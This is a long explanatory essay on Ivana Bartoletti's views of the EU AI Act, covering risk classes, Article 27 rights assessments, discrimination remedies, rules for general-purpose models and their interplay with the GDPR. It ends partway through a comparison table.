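# Ivana Bartoletti's commentary on the EU AI Act

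## The AI Act and Bartoletti's place in the debate

Ivana Bartoletti is a privacy and AI governance executive at Wipro, an Indian technology services company, and an expert for the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU. She has written and spoken about the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, since at least 2022. She defends it as sound product regulation, like the EU's rules for toys, lifts and medical devices. She has also asked for more protection of people's rights than the draft law gave, especially against discrimination.

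That puts her between two camps that formed the day the European Commission published its proposal. The digital rights group Access Now wrote in *EU takes minimal steps to regulate harmful AI systems* that the text fell short of the minimum needed to safeguard human rights. The industry association DIGITALEUROPE welcomed the law's method in *New AI rules must be streamlined* (2021) but doubted that its requirements were simple and clear enough. Bartoletti accepts the method, as the industry did, and shares much of the rights groups' worry about the people AI systems affect.

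### How the Act works

The Act sets duties according to the risk of a use. The European Commission's *AI Act*, its online guide to the law, has four levels:

- Unacceptable risk: the Act bans the practice. Social scoring, which means rating people by their behaviour or personal traits, is one example.
- High risk: companies may sell and use the system if they meet strict requirements. Software that sorts CVs for recruiters falls here.
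- Limited risk: the main duty is openness. A company that runs a chatbot must let people know that they are dealing with a machine.
- Minimal or no risk: the Act adds no duties of its own. Most AI systems are at this level, spam filters among them.

The list of bans has grown to nine. Eight have applied since February 2025. The ninth, which takes effect in December 2026, covers systems that generate child abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. General-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, have their own rules in addition to the four levels.

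Most of the law's detail concerns high-risk systems. Bartoletti (2024) explains in *A Digital Union Based on European Values* that a system may be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product that EU safety law already covers, such as a car or a medical device. A system may also be high-risk because it is used in one of the sensitive areas listed in an annex to the Act, including education, hiring, essential services, policing, migration and the courts. In both cases the company behind the system must manage its risks, control the quality of its training data, make human oversight possible and guard against cyberattack. Before the system goes on sale, a conformity assessment must show that it meets these requirements. For most uses in the annex, the company does the assessment itself and affixes the CE marking. If the company has followed the EU's harmonised technical standards,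 the law presumes that the system complies.

This is what Bartoletti means when she writes that the Act comes from "a product legislation approach". She adds that the approach is "not context-specific but horizontal". It is horizontal in that one law covers every sector, but whether a given system counts as high-risk still depends heavily on context. The Act may impose no duties on text-ranking software in a library catalogue but many on the same software in a recruitment office.

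Under the AI Act, a provider develops an AI system or model and places it on the market under its own name, while a deployer uses the system in its professional work. If a software company sells a CV-ranking tool to a bank, the software company is the provider and the bank is the deployer. The job applicant is neither. Providers have most of the duties for high-risk systems, because product law applies mainly before a product is sold. Deployers have lighter duties, though some must carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a high-risk system.

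Bartoletti's terms differ slightly from the Act's, which can mislead readers. Bartoletti and Xenidis (2022), in *Preliminary draft Council of Europe study on the impact of artificial intelligence*, call the deployer a "user", as the Commission's draft did, and call job candidates, customers and taxpayers "end users". They point out that an organisation that builds a system for itself is both provider and user. Bartoletti still writes "users" in her 2024 book.

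The Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021, according to eucrim's *Commission Proposes Artificial Intelligence Act*. The European Parliament adopted its position on 14 June 2023. In December 2023, Parliament and the member states reached a political agreement in closed-door talks known as the trilogue, which Bartoletti calls "rather obscure". The EU gave final approval in 2024, according to Articolotre's *Intelligenza artificiale e diritti* (2026), and the Act entered into force on 1 August of that year. Its duties apply in stages, and the EU has since postponed those for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to BitMAT's *AI Act*.

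A comment's date determines which version of the text it addresses. In October 2022 Bartoletti and Xenidis were working with a draft that defined AI as software developed with one or more listed techniques, from machine learning to statistical methods. By the time of her book, the negotiators had switched to a definition modelled on that of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. It covers machine-based systems that infer from their input how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions. The fundamental rights impact assessment was also missing from the Commission's 2021 proposal, and Bartoletti credits members of Parliament and civil society groups with getting it in. A 2022 complaint about weak protection therefore concerns a weaker text than the one now in force.

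### Her work on AI and rights

Bartoletti trained in law and political science. In AI Magazine's *The AI Interview* (2026), she traces her move into technology to an interest in who holds power and whose interests it serves. She is now Vice President and Global Chief Privacy and AI Governance Officer at Wipro, which has more than 233,000 employees. Her role covers Wipro's own systems and its work for clients, and includes working with engineering, legal and product teams to turn principles on privacy and AI into working procedures.

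Her work for the Council of Europe bears more directly on her criticism of the Act. With Raphaële Xenidis, a scholar of EU law, she wrote a study of AI, equality and discrimination for the organisation's committees on gender equality and on discrimination and inclusion. A new committee then began drafting a recommendation to governments on the same subject. The Council of Europe's *Report of the 1st meeting*, from February 2024, lists Bartoletti among six independent experts. She was still on the list in October 2025, according to the *Report of the 4th meeting* (2025), but had excused herself from the session at which the committee agreed its draft. The Committee of Ministers, the organisation's decision-making body, adopted the recommendation on 4 March 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). It is non-binding guidance to member states and is separate from the AI Act. Government delegates negotiated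 it line by line, so it is not a statement of Bartoletti's own opinion, although she said in 2024 that the study had guided the drafting.

She also founded Women Leading in AI. As she told Visetti (2024) in *La discriminazione degli algoritmi non è solo una questione tecnica*, the network dates from 2018 and brings together women from across the field, including programmers, scientists, lawyers, journalists and politicians. It drew up ten principles and ten recommendations for regulating AI and addressed them to governments. In 2022 she helped launch AUDRi, a coalition for human rights in the digital world, according to her Internet Governance Forum biography.

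Her book *An Artificial Revolution: On Power, Politics and AI*, which HuffPost UK's *Ivana Bartoletti* lists as published by the Indigo Press, came out in 2020, before the Commission proposed the Act, so it does not discuss it. Power has remained a theme of hers, however, and she again called AI "a question of power" in a statement that Outsourcing Today (2026) printed.

### What she has said, and when

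Bartoletti made her most detailed criticism of the Act with a co-author, before negotiators had settled the law. Her fullest judgement of it as sole author also predates the final text. Her later commentary consists mostly of interviews and short pieces, several of them undated.

No statement by Bartoletti on the 2021 proposal has been found in English or Italian. The closest is a talk she gave that year at the European congress of the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), titled "Fairness in AI Between Privacy and Anti-Discrimination Legislation", according to the IAPP's speaker profile, *Ivana Bartoletti*. The title shows that she was already concerned with the subject, but not what she thought of the Commission's text.

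The preliminary draft of the Council of Europe study followed on 21 October 2022. It is unfinished (the executive summary is a heading over a blank page), so it shows Bartoletti and Xenidis's approach better than their conclusions. They argue that bias can enter at any point in a system's life, not only through data. They think the law should regulate the whole arrangement of people and software, "not AI taken in isolation". A pure product law, however well made, was therefore unlikely to satisfy them.

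The finished study appeared in August 2023, and the committee on discrimination adopted it that year, according to the Council of Europe's *Equality and Artificial Intelligence* page. It is the main source for the criticism that existing law, and the Act as then drafted, left gaps in the protection against algorithmic discrimination. However, the study predates the December 2023 agreement on the Act, and Bartoletti wrote it with a co-author, so its statements can't be attributed to her alone.

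In the 2024 interview with Visetti, Bartoletti singles out reversing the burden of proof as among the study's strongest proposals. The law would presume that an AI system discriminates unless its developers prove otherwise. She limits this to systems whose makers have taken no preventive steps, such as an impact assessment or an audit. Because she argues for the idea in her own voice, it can count as her own view. The proposal goes beyond the AI Act, but in the same answer she welcomes the Act's adoption, saying that its requirements and conformity assessment make the task easier.

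Bartoletti published her 2024 book on 12 June, about seven weeks before the Act entered into force. It is a primer for newcomers, and only about seven of its roughly 100 pages cover the Act. She says it aims to explain how digital technology has developed, from the internet to today's large models, survey what the EU has done to gain "technological sovereignty" (less dependence on foreign technology), and acknowledge that Europe still lags behind. She writes that it is "too early" for a final judgement on the Act and that the law will need fine-tuning and attention from the courts, but that Europeans "ought to celebrate" that the EU has gone first.

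The book shows how Bartoletti judged the political agreement of December 2023, but it is a poor guide to what the final articles of the AI Act require. Its list of banned practices follows that agreement, while its account of the high-risk duties still draws on the 2021 proposal, and Bartoletti says she did not yet have all the details on general-purpose AI.

The later and undated items are less detailed. In the AI Business podcast episode *Wipro Global Chief Privacy Officer on the EU AI Act's Impact*, Bartoletti discusses how the Act differs from other countries' rules and why AI, which keeps changing, is harder to regulate than nuclear energy. The listing gives no date, but her shorter job title suggests the episode was recorded before the end of 2024. In Computer & Automation's *Regulation can stimulate innovation*, also undated, she again places the Act within European product regulation.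 Data Centre Solutions' video interview *AI regulation* covers how far new AI rules rely on older privacy and non-discrimination law.

In December 2024 she told Samaan (2024), in *AI literacy is 'crucial' for individuals and more regulation is needed*, that companies and governments must do more to protect people from the misuse of AI. In May 2026 she told AI Magazine that complying with regulation is only a starting point, and that companies should aim for systems that a fully informed person would trust. Both remarks fit her view of the Act, but they are about regulation in general and would not settle a question about a particular article.

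### Her interests

Wipro sells AI services and must comply with the Act when it places systems on the EU market or uses them there. A stricter law would raise its costs, but would probably also raise demand for its advice, because the question it answers for clients, as Bartoletti told AI Magazine, is "not simply how to use AI, but how to govern it". Her praise for regulation therefore does not clearly go against her employer's interest, and it is fair to give it somewhat less weight. Her statements about Wipro itself warrant more caution, such as her claim in The Week's *DPI success vast tech talent pool positions India strongly in AI* (2026) that the company takes AI governance "really seriously". But her support for reversing the burden of proof is hard to explain by commercial interest, since that rule would make it easier to sue companies that build AI systems, including Wipro.

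The Council of Europe lists her as an "independent" expert and openly prints her Wipro post next to her name. "Independent" seems to mean that she does not represent a government, since Wipro has a stake in the matter.

The 2024 book also has a political affiliation. Its publisher, the Foundation for European Progressive Studies (FEPS), is social democratic, and the editors write that their authors share its values and objectives. Bartoletti is a former chair of the Fabian Society, a British think tank on the left. The European Parliament helped fund the book, and one of its endorsements is by Brando Benifei, who steered the Act through Parliament as co-rapporteur. FEPS (2021) had already published an article by Benifei in May 2021 that called the proposal "an excellent base" and asked for better protection of workers and fewer openings for abuse by governments. Bartoletti's stance three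 years later is similar. Parliament gives grants to the foundations of European parties across the spectrum, so its funding of the book matters less than it may seem to. The funding is still relevant when she credits members of Parliament with the Act's safeguards.

Bartoletti told AI Magazine in May 2026 that writing, advising governments and speaking at conferences all matter, but that anyone who hopes to change how companies build and use AI needs to work in one. She said the people who make the real decisions are there, and she "wanted to be in that room". She regards her public work as part of the same job because, in her view, nobody can do serious policy work "without understanding how organisations actually function".

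## Risk classes and the protection of fundamental rights

A risk class determines what a company must do before it sells or uses an AI system, but it doesn't settle what people can do once a system has treated them unfairly. That question is central to *Study on the impact of artificial intelligence systems*, which Bartoletti and Xenidis (2023) wrote for the Council of Europe. Only about two of its roughly 90 pages cover the draft AI Act, yet they contain the most precise criticism of the Act published under Bartoletti's name.

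### The 2023 criticism of the draft

Bartoletti and Xenidis call the draft's transparency duties "promising" as a way to reduce bias, in particular the duties on training data and on the criteria behind decisions. They then report two criticisms that others made in a 2022 study for the European Parliament's research service. One is that the draft treats AI as a product, so victims of discrimination, and organisations acting for them, have no procedure for demanding changes to a system already in use. The other is that neither providers nor users have to assess a system's effect on human rights beforehand.

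They do not say outright that they agree, although their recommendations address both points. They themselves find it "regrettable" that no clause requires AI systems to promote equality. Such a duty would oblige a company to act against an existing imbalance, which a ban on discrimination allows it to leave in place. Bartoletti gives an example in her 2024 book: if women have traditionally earned less than men, software will follow that pattern unless employers consciously decide to show women adverts for better-paid jobs.

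Such a clause would fit awkwardly into product law. A conformity assessment can check training data, but it is hard to see what test would show that a credit-scoring tool promotes equality. Bartoletti and Xenidis point to Norway, whose equality act obliges public authorities and employers to work actively for equality. Placing the duty on organisations rather than products looks more workable.

Their criticism concerns the Commission's 2021 text. Parliament had adopted its own version two months before the study came out. According to Smuha and Yeung, in *The European Union's AI Act*, that version introduced remedies for affected people and mandatory fundamental rights impact assessments for high-risk systems. Parliament, one of the negotiating institutions, had therefore already answered the two criticisms that Bartoletti and Xenidis report, but not the one they make themselves.

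### Assessments and a presumption of bias

The study's recommendations are for the Council of Europe's member states, so they are not proposed amendments to the AI Act. They rest on the premise that bias in AI is foreseeable. A system that learns from past decisions will very probably repeat the inequality in them unless somebody takes precautions, and Bartoletti and Xenidis conclude that an organisation is negligent if it takes none.

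The main precaution is an impact assessment by providers and users alike, which they would repeat throughout the system's life. It would cover every ground of discrimination in the European Convention on Human Rights, and the public would be able to read it. The results "could determine" whether a system may enter the market at all, and riskier systems might also need a certificate or a licence. The assessment has four stages:

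1. Identify the risks to equality and non-discrimination.
2. Judge how likely and how severe the effects are.
3. Establish who is responsible for limiting those effects, and what part the affected people play.
4. Choose countermeasures, and keep checking whether they work.

States would adjust the assessment duty to an organisation's size and economic power. A state that did not want to make assessments compulsory could still tell judges to consider them in discrimination cases. Bartoletti and Xenidis concede that nobody has yet standardised a truly accountable way of doing assessments, which is a serious gap in a scheme that might keep products off the market.

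The second part of the remedy is for people who go to court. European discrimination law already shifts the burden of proof to the defendant, but only after the claimant has presented facts that suggest discrimination. The European Court of Justice made that first step easier in 1989, in a case about pay at the Danish company Danfoss. If women earn less on average under an opaque pay system, the employer must prove that the system is fair. An online loan applicant is in a worse position than those employees, because the applicant sees only their own result and has no colleagues to compare it with.

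Under the proposal, a court would look at what the organisation had done to prevent bias. If it had carried out a meaningful assessment, audit or certification, the ordinary rules would apply. If it had done nothing, the court would presume that the system was biased, and the organisation would have to show that it complied with discrimination law. Judges would mostly weigh precautions, which they are used to doing, rather than having to choose between statistical definitions of fairness.

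Bartoletti and Xenidis stress that this is a presumption of bias, not of discrimination, since a biased system does not always discriminate unlawfully. In her 2024 interview with Visetti, Bartoletti dropped the distinction and placed the burden on developers. In the study, the burden falls mainly on the organisations that use the systems, though some passages place it on developers as well. The study is a safer guide to what she and Xenidis proposed than her more sweeping account in the interview.

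The proposal helps the victims of careless organisations most. According to the proposal, checking for every possible bias is impossible, so a careful company may still run a biased system, and the person it harms would have to prove the case in the ordinary way. For such cases, the proposal calls for public equality bodies to investigate, for instance by submitting matched CVs or credit applications from different groups and comparing the answers.

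### Who must carry out an assessment under Article 27

The Act that the EU adopted in 2024 does require a fundamental rights impact assessment, but from far fewer organisations. *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the IAACT* (2025), a report by the Spanish consumer federation CECU, lists them: public bodies, private companies that deliver public services, and deployers that use AI for credit scoring or for risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance. Systems that manage critical infrastructure, such as the electricity supply, are exempt.

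Before first use, the deployer must set out:

- the process in which it will use the system
- how long and how often it will use it
- which groups of people the system is likely to affect
- the specific risks of harm to those groups
- how humans will oversee the system
- what it will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain.

These points overlap a good deal with the four stages in the study. The main difference is what happens to the answers. The deployer sends them to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces product rules, and may then start using the system without waiting for approval. Public authorities must also enter a summary in an EU database, but a bank does not have to publish anything. Providers have no duty under Article 27, but they must consider risks to fundamental rights as part of risk management for high-risk systems.

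Deployers do not have to do the assessment yet, because the postponement of the high-risk rules has moved the start from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) gives this date for systems in the Act's annex.

### A loan and a job application

Two cases from the study show what Article 27 does and doesn't cover. In Finland, a lender rejected a man's online loan application. The Non-Discrimination Ombudsman investigated and found that the lender's statistical model used age, gender, language and place of residence, but not his credit history. He lost points for being male, speaking Finnish and living in the countryside. The equality tribunal ruled that this was direct discrimination on several grounds.

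Under the Act, a bank that used an AI system of this kind would have to do the assessment, naming the groups the system affects and the specific risks to each. It would be difficult to do that honestly for the Finnish model without noticing the problem. However, the model may be too simple to count as AI, since a basic scorecard may fall outside the definition the EU finally adopted.

Banks have begun to prepare. In *Assessing the Impact of Artificial Intelligence Systems on Fundamental Rights*, Cosentini, Pollicino and colleagues combine a questionnaire with a matrix and apply the method to a lending case called LoanLens. Several of them work for Intesa Sanpaolo, an Italian bank that will be subject to the rule, so the method is partly the work of a regulated company. Still, it suggests that a bank can carry out the duty.

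In the other case, Reuters reported in 2018 that Amazon had built a program to pick the best candidates from their CVs. The program had learned from ten years of applications, mostly from men, and it marked women down. Removing words like "women" did not help, because the program could infer a candidate's sex from other details. Amazon abandoned the program.

Recruitment software and credit scoring are both high-risk under the Act, but a private employer that uses software to screen CVs does not have to carry out the Article 27 assessment unless it provides a public service. A public hospital that uses software to choose between nurses must therefore do an assessment, while a supermarket chain that uses the same software to choose between cashiers need not. Even within a single bank, the duty covers the tool that scores borrowers but not the tool that ranks job applicants.

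The supermarket's applicants have some protection. The software's provider must examine the training data for bias, and the supermarket must arrange human oversight and tell candidates that it is using the system. The supermarket will often also need a data protection impact assessment. Amazon built its program for itself, so under the Act it would have had a provider's duties, including examining those ten years of CVs for bias. Applicants are less protected when an employer buys its software, because the vendor knows the training data but not the people who will apply, and the employer who knows them has no duty to write down what could go wrong for each group.

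Article 27 does not require most private employers to carry out an impact assessment. This limit can be defended, since employers are numerous and often small, and the law already places most of the obligations on the vendor. But Bartoletti and Xenidis say they emphasise two sectors, employment and education, and their first examples of discrimination are from hiring. Rautio (2026), the director of the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency, also uses a biased recruitment system to explain why impact assessments matter.

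### Complaints and the AI Liability Directive

Article 85 partly addresses the other criticism that Bartoletti and Xenidis reported, the lack of a complaints procedure. Any person or organisation with grounds to think that somebody has broken the Act may complain to the market surveillance authority, without having to show that the system harmed them. The authority must take the complaint into account in its work and can order a company to correct or withdraw a system.

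But complainants cannot insist on that outcome, and Article 85 gives them no compensation. Parliament had wanted a right to challenge the authority in court, but the final text leaves this to other law. The article has applied since August 2026, but most of the rules that a rejected borrower or job applicant would want to rely on do not apply yet. A complaint about a banned practice already has a legal basis, but one about poor training data in a CV tool will not have one until December 2027. Consumer organisations may also bring collective actions over breaches of the Act, which could help borrowers but probably not job applicants, who are not acting as consumers.

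None of this changes the burden of proof, which Bartoletti and Xenidis expected a separate law to ease. The AI Liability Directive, which the Commission proposed in September 2022, would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. Under certain conditions, courts could also have presumed that a company's fault had caused the system's harmful output. Bartoletti and Xenidis wanted the Council of Europe to draw on these rules in discrimination cases. The presumption they proposed went further, since under the directive victims would still have had to prove the fault in most cases.

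The directive never became law. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and withdrew it that October. The revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, covers software and makes some facts easier to prove. But it does not count discrimination by itself as damage, so it does not help someone whose only loss is a job or a loan. That person has to rely on older equality laws. The Finnish borrower won under those laws, and a public ombudsman did the investigating. His case supports the study's call for stronger equality bodies at least as much as its call for a new presumption.

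### Bartoletti on the risk classes

In her 2024 book, Bartoletti gives lukewarm approval to the high-risk label for hiring tools. She writes that vendors promise efficiency and less bias, but that the tools have not yet lived up to this promise. The label subjects the tools to "at least some control".

She is more critical of how the negotiators drew the line between banned and permitted uses. Her main example is software that claims to read emotions from faces. She writes that there is no good evidence that facial expressions reveal what a person feels. Members of Parliament wanted a complete ban for that reason, while governments wanted to use the technology to fight crime. The negotiators banned it in education and at work but still permitted it in migration control. On her account, this line reflects a bargain between institutions rather than a difference in risk, because the software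 is no more able to read an asylum seeker's feelings than an employee's.

Another difficulty is that a model's risk can change. In undated slides on the study, Bartoletti and Xenidis write that a model that was low-risk yesterday "may be high-risk today", because it learns from new data and may stop being fair. They mean the actual danger, whereas the Act classifies systems by their intended use. A spam filter that began to discard messages from people with foreign names would stay in the lowest class. The Act requires providers to monitor high-risk systems after sale, and deployers under Article 27 to update their assessments when the answers in them are out of date, but it has no comparable check for systems in the lower classes.

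The book is more hopeful about impact assessments than the final law justifies. Bartoletti credits the assessment to Parliament and civil society and describes it as a requirement "for high-risk AI", with no exception for private employers, though she notes that this was the position at the time of writing. Parliament had asked for the broad version, but the narrower one became law, so her best evidence that the Act protects rights is weaker than it looked to her. The idea also predates the parliamentary campaign. Smuha and Yeung recall that an expert group advising the Commission, which Smuha coordinated and Yeung belonged to, had recommended such assessments in 2019.

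### Too little protection, or too little attention to risk

The legal scholars Smuha and Yeung largely share the 2023 study's diagnosis but judge the Act more harshly than Bartoletti does. They object that the EU regulates AI like toys or measuring instruments, although AI systems are part of complex arrangements of people and technology. They argue that the Act "may deliver far less than it promises" because it leaves critical tasks to providers, with too little oversight and no effective redress. They dismiss Parliament's added references to democracy and the rule of law as "little more than rhetorical flourishes".

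They object in particular to a rule that lets providers decide for themselves that a system in a listed area is not high-risk. In *Assessing high-risk artificial intelligence* (2025), which draws on interviews with developers, sellers and users of AI, the EU's own rights agency, FRA, raises a related worry that the Act's broad definitions could open loopholes. The danger is small in the loan and CV examples, because both tools profile people and a provider may not use this exemption for a system that does. But the broader objection to self-assessment applies to both. The vendor of a CV tool certifies its own product, the private employer does not have to carry out a rights assessment, and the applicant can complain but cannot compel anyone to act.

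Other scholars disagree about the Act's basic method. *The Pitfalls of the European Union's Risk-Based Approach to Digital Rulemaking* contrasts the Act with the GDPR and argues that the move from rights to risks weakens protection. Mantelero (2025) sees a weakness in a mainly risk-based law that is not centred on principles made for AI. Pavlidis, in *The EU AI Act and the Rights-Based Approach to Technological Governance*, argues instead that rights work within the Act as "legal thresholds and procedural triggers". Article 27 fits his description where it applies, since a bank's plan to score borrowers triggers a procedure about their rights. Where the article does not apply, Smuha and Yeung are more convincing.

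Martin Ebers, another legal scholar, makes a different criticism. In his 2024 article *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, he agrees with regulating by risk but finds that important parts of the Act do not do so, because the legislators set the categories in advance, relied on little empirical evidence and did not weigh a system's benefits against its dangers. He thinks the EU can correct this through guidelines, standards and updates to the lists. Bartoletti's examples of emotion recognition and the bank with two tools support his criticism. The Act puts both of the bank's tools in the same risk class but requires a rights assessment for only one, a difference that their risk does not explain.

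Bartoletti expects the Act to need fine-tuning, which is close to Ebers's view, but they would probably disagree about how to change it. Ebers wants duties to depend on evidence of risk, which would mean lighter rules for systems that turn out to be harmless. The 2023 study treats bias as likely until an organisation has taken precautions, so the burden of uncertainty falls on the organisation. This approach is easier to justify for hiring and credit, where the study documents actual cases of bias, than for every use of AI.

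The pressure on legislators in 2026 has come mostly from people who want less regulation. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) considers the requirements for high-risk systems excessive and calls that year's changes "more cosmetic than real", since in her view the EU has only given itself more time. If the EU reopens the substance of the high-risk rules before December 2027, an extension of Article 27 to private employers will have to compete with demands like hers.

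## General-purpose models and data protection law

The AI Act's risk classes depend on a system's intended purpose, as the European Commission confirms in its questions and answers on the law. This suits a tool built to rank CVs, but not the model behind a chatbot, which can rank CVs, draft contracts and write poems. The model's developer cannot list all its purposes, let alone sort them by risk.

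Few people saw the problem when the Commission published its proposal in April 2021. ChatGPT appeared nineteen months later, during the negotiations, and lawmakers had to fit rules for such models into a text with no obvious place for them.

### The rules for general-purpose models

They decided to regulate the model separately from the systems that companies build on it. Since August 2025 the provider of a general-purpose AI model has had to:

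- keep technical documentation about the model
- give companies that build on the model the information they need to comply with the Act themselves
- have a policy for respecting EU copyright law, including the wishes of rights holders who have opted out of data mining
- publish a summary of the training content, using a template from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

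Providers of open-source models are exempt from the duties to document their models and inform other companies, unless the model poses a systemic risk. The Commission's examples of systemic risks include models that could help someone build a biological weapon, enable large cyberattacks or escape human control. The Act presumes such a risk if training the model took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, or basic calculations. A provider can try to show that its model is not among the most advanced, and the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. Providers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattack.

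A software company that turns a general-purpose model into a CV-ranking tool becomes the provider of a high-risk system and is responsible for it, even though it did not train the model and may know little about the training data. The Act requires model providers to pass on information to help companies in this position. Many employers probably don't know that they may also take on a provider's duties if they ask an ordinary chatbot to rank applicants. The Act gives those duties to anyone who puts a system to a new, high-risk purpose.

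### Bartoletti on foundation models

In her 2024 book, Bartoletti uses the older term "foundation models" for large systems that can perform many different tasks. Her brief summary of the December 2023 agreement is mostly accurate. She describes a "special regime" based on transparency, with risk management, cybersecurity and adversarial testing for models that pose systemic risks. She lists energy reporting among these extra duties, but the final Act makes energy use part of the ordinary technical documentation.

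Bartoletti gives her own opinions elsewhere in the book. She takes seriously the argument that a chatbot that can read users' moods could manipulate them more effectively than any salesperson, and she wants regulators to consider banning platforms from tracking people's emotions in real time to persuade them. The Act doesn't go that far. It has a limited ban on emotion recognition and forbids manipulative techniques likely to cause significant harm, but a shopping assistant that adapts its pitch to a customer's tone of voice could fall outside both.

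Bartoletti argued on the AI Business podcast, apparently in July 2023, that AI is harder to regulate than nuclear energy because it keeps changing. The comparison was topical, as OpenAI's leaders had suggested in May 2023 that the most powerful AI might need an international body like the International Atomic Energy Agency.

There are good reasons for her view. Developers update a model after release, customers find new uses for it, and anyone can copy and retrain it if the developer has published its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. A power station, by contrast, stays in one place and runs on material that inspectors can weigh. The Act's history also supports her view, since the release of ChatGPT made the first draft outdated before it could become law.

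The largest models still need enormous data centres, which are hard to hide, and the compute threshold relies on this. Its weakness is that developers keep learning to get more out of the same amount of computation, so a fixed threshold gradually becomes a worse measure of what a model can do. The Commission may change the threshold for this reason.

### The Code of Practice

The Act states the duties of model providers in general terms, and a voluntary Code of Practice spells out how to meet them. Bartoletti commented on the code in *EU values as a catalyst for European AI growth?*, an article for OVE, the Austrian electrotechnical association. The article is undated, but its references to a "recent" fine on Apple and a Commission plan of 9 April suggest it was written in spring 2025. She writes that weakening the code "is a mistake". She argues that without checks before products enter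 the market, poor-quality AI could get into European businesses and "harm entire supply chains".

She does not say which changes she had in mind. The final code came out on 10 July 2025, so she was probably reacting to the drafts. It has three chapters:

- **Transparency:** a standard form for documenting a model, and commitments to inform the companies that build on it.
- **Copyright:** a policy for lawful data collection and a contact point for complaints from rights holders.
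- **Safety and security:** for models with systemic risk only. Companies must assess and limit the dangers, usually bring in independent evaluators, and report to the AI Office when they release a model.

Companies that had signed the code by August 2025 included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act.

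Meta's complaint is one argument for a lighter code. Google signed but warned that the rules could slow the development of AI in Europe. Bartoletti notes in her book that Germany, Italy and France had earlier wanted less stringent requirements in the Act itself for the sake of competitiveness. Because companies can decline to sign a voluntary code, a modest text that the main developers follow may also achieve more than a demanding one that they reject.

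Bartoletti's argument about supply chains is strongest when applied to the transparency chapter. The vendor of a CV tool cannot test for every flaw in a model that another company trained, and any flaw it misses reaches all its customers. Complying with the duties on high-risk systems would reveal some of these flaws, but those duties do not apply yet. Until they do, the vendor has to rely heavily on what the model's developer discloses.

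The argument is weaker as a call for checks before sale, because even the strict version of the code would not have made model providers wait for an authority's approval. Discrimination, her main concern, is also not among the four risks that signatories must always examine, which are weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Signatories must, however, consider whether a model poses other risks to fundamental rights. Bartoletti also has an interest in such rules, because Wipro builds systems for clients and benefits when the developers of the underlying models have to tell it more.

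### Fairness and automated decisions under the GDPR

Regulators could already act against general-purpose models before the AI Act. In 2023 the Italian data protection authority stopped ChatGPT from processing Italian users' data. OpenAI then let users delete their chats and added safeguards on how long it kept data. Bartoletti calls these guarantees useful but complains that they came "by reaction" rather than "by design".

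The authority relied on the GDPR, the EU's law on personal data. As Fazlioglu (2026) notes in *EU AI Act*, an overview of how the AI Act and the GDPR interact, the GDPR protects a fundamental right directly. It therefore lets people bring their own claims against a company, which product law mostly does not.

In 2023, Bartoletti and Xenidis examined how far these claims help against discrimination. They start from the GDPR's principle of fairness, which forbids using personal data in ways that are "detrimental, discriminatory, unexpected or misleading" to the person concerned. In their view, fairness can require an open procedure, as in a 2021 ruling by Italy's highest court that consent is invalid if the algorithm is not transparent, because people can't agree to what they can't understand. It can also protect the weaker party, since a company that controls an algorithm knows far more than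 the people the algorithm sorts.

Bartoletti and Xenidis are less confident about Article 22, which gives people a right not to be subject to certain automated decisions. It covers only fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, and they write that these conditions make the right hard to assert. If a bank employee looks at a computer's score and then rejects the loan, the bank can argue that a human decided. Applicants may not even know that an algorithm was involved, and so may not know there is anything to challenge.

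The third difficulty is secrecy. Finding bias in a system requires examining it, but a company may claim its algorithm as a trade secret. Bartoletti and Xenidis mention cryptographic methods that might one day let an outsider query a system without seeing its code, and concede that this is "still a long way off". They also cite a 2020 Council of Europe recommendation that trade secrets should not hinder transparency or human rights assessments.

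### A right to an explanation

Bartoletti and Xenidis also state flatly that the GDPR "does not offer a right to explanation", citing a 2017 article by Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi. That was a common reading in August 2023, but the European Court of Justice has since ruled that the GDPR does offer such a right.

In December 2023 the court ruled in a case about Schufa, a German credit agency, that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. Lenders therefore can no longer easily avoid Article 22 by having an employee glance at the score. In February 2025 the court ruled in the case of an Austrian woman who was refused a €10-a-month phone contract because of her credit rating. It held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the agency had used her data to produce the rating. If the agency claimed a trade secret, it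 had to show the information to the authority or court, which would weigh her interest in an explanation against the agency's interest in secrecy. These rulings address much of the study's criticism, at least where an automated score largely determines the outcome.

Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to an explanation that applies even if the system did not make the decision alone. As Manis (2026) explains in *Decisioni automatizzate tra GDPR e AI Act*, it covers decisions that a deployer bases on a high-risk system's output. If the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and the person affected believes that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights, the deployer must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The deployer must also disclose that it uses such a system, so people are more likely to know that they can ask for an explanation.

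The Article 86 right to an explanation particularly helps rejected job applicants, because a supermarket that is exempt from the Article 27 assessment must still give them one. The right covers the uses in the Act's annex except critical infrastructure, and applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it. It will probably have little practical effect before the high-risk rules start. It also doesn't specify how much an employer must reveal if the vendor has withheld the details from the employer too.

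Bartoletti asks for the same thing in her own name in *Wipro’s Ivana Bartoletti on AI Governance and Privacy*, an undated AI Magazine interview, where she says that a person who is denied a loan should learn the reasoning behind the decision. She presents this as a matter of trust for companies and says they should do more than comply with the law, though for loans the law now requires much of what she recommends.

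### Two assessments for one system

A bank that scores borrowers with AI will have to assess the same system under both laws.

| | Data protection impact assessment | Fundamental rights impact assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | GDPR, Article 35 | AI Act, Article 27 |
| When | Before using personal data in a way likely to create a high risk for people | Before the first use of a high-risk system, for certain deployers |
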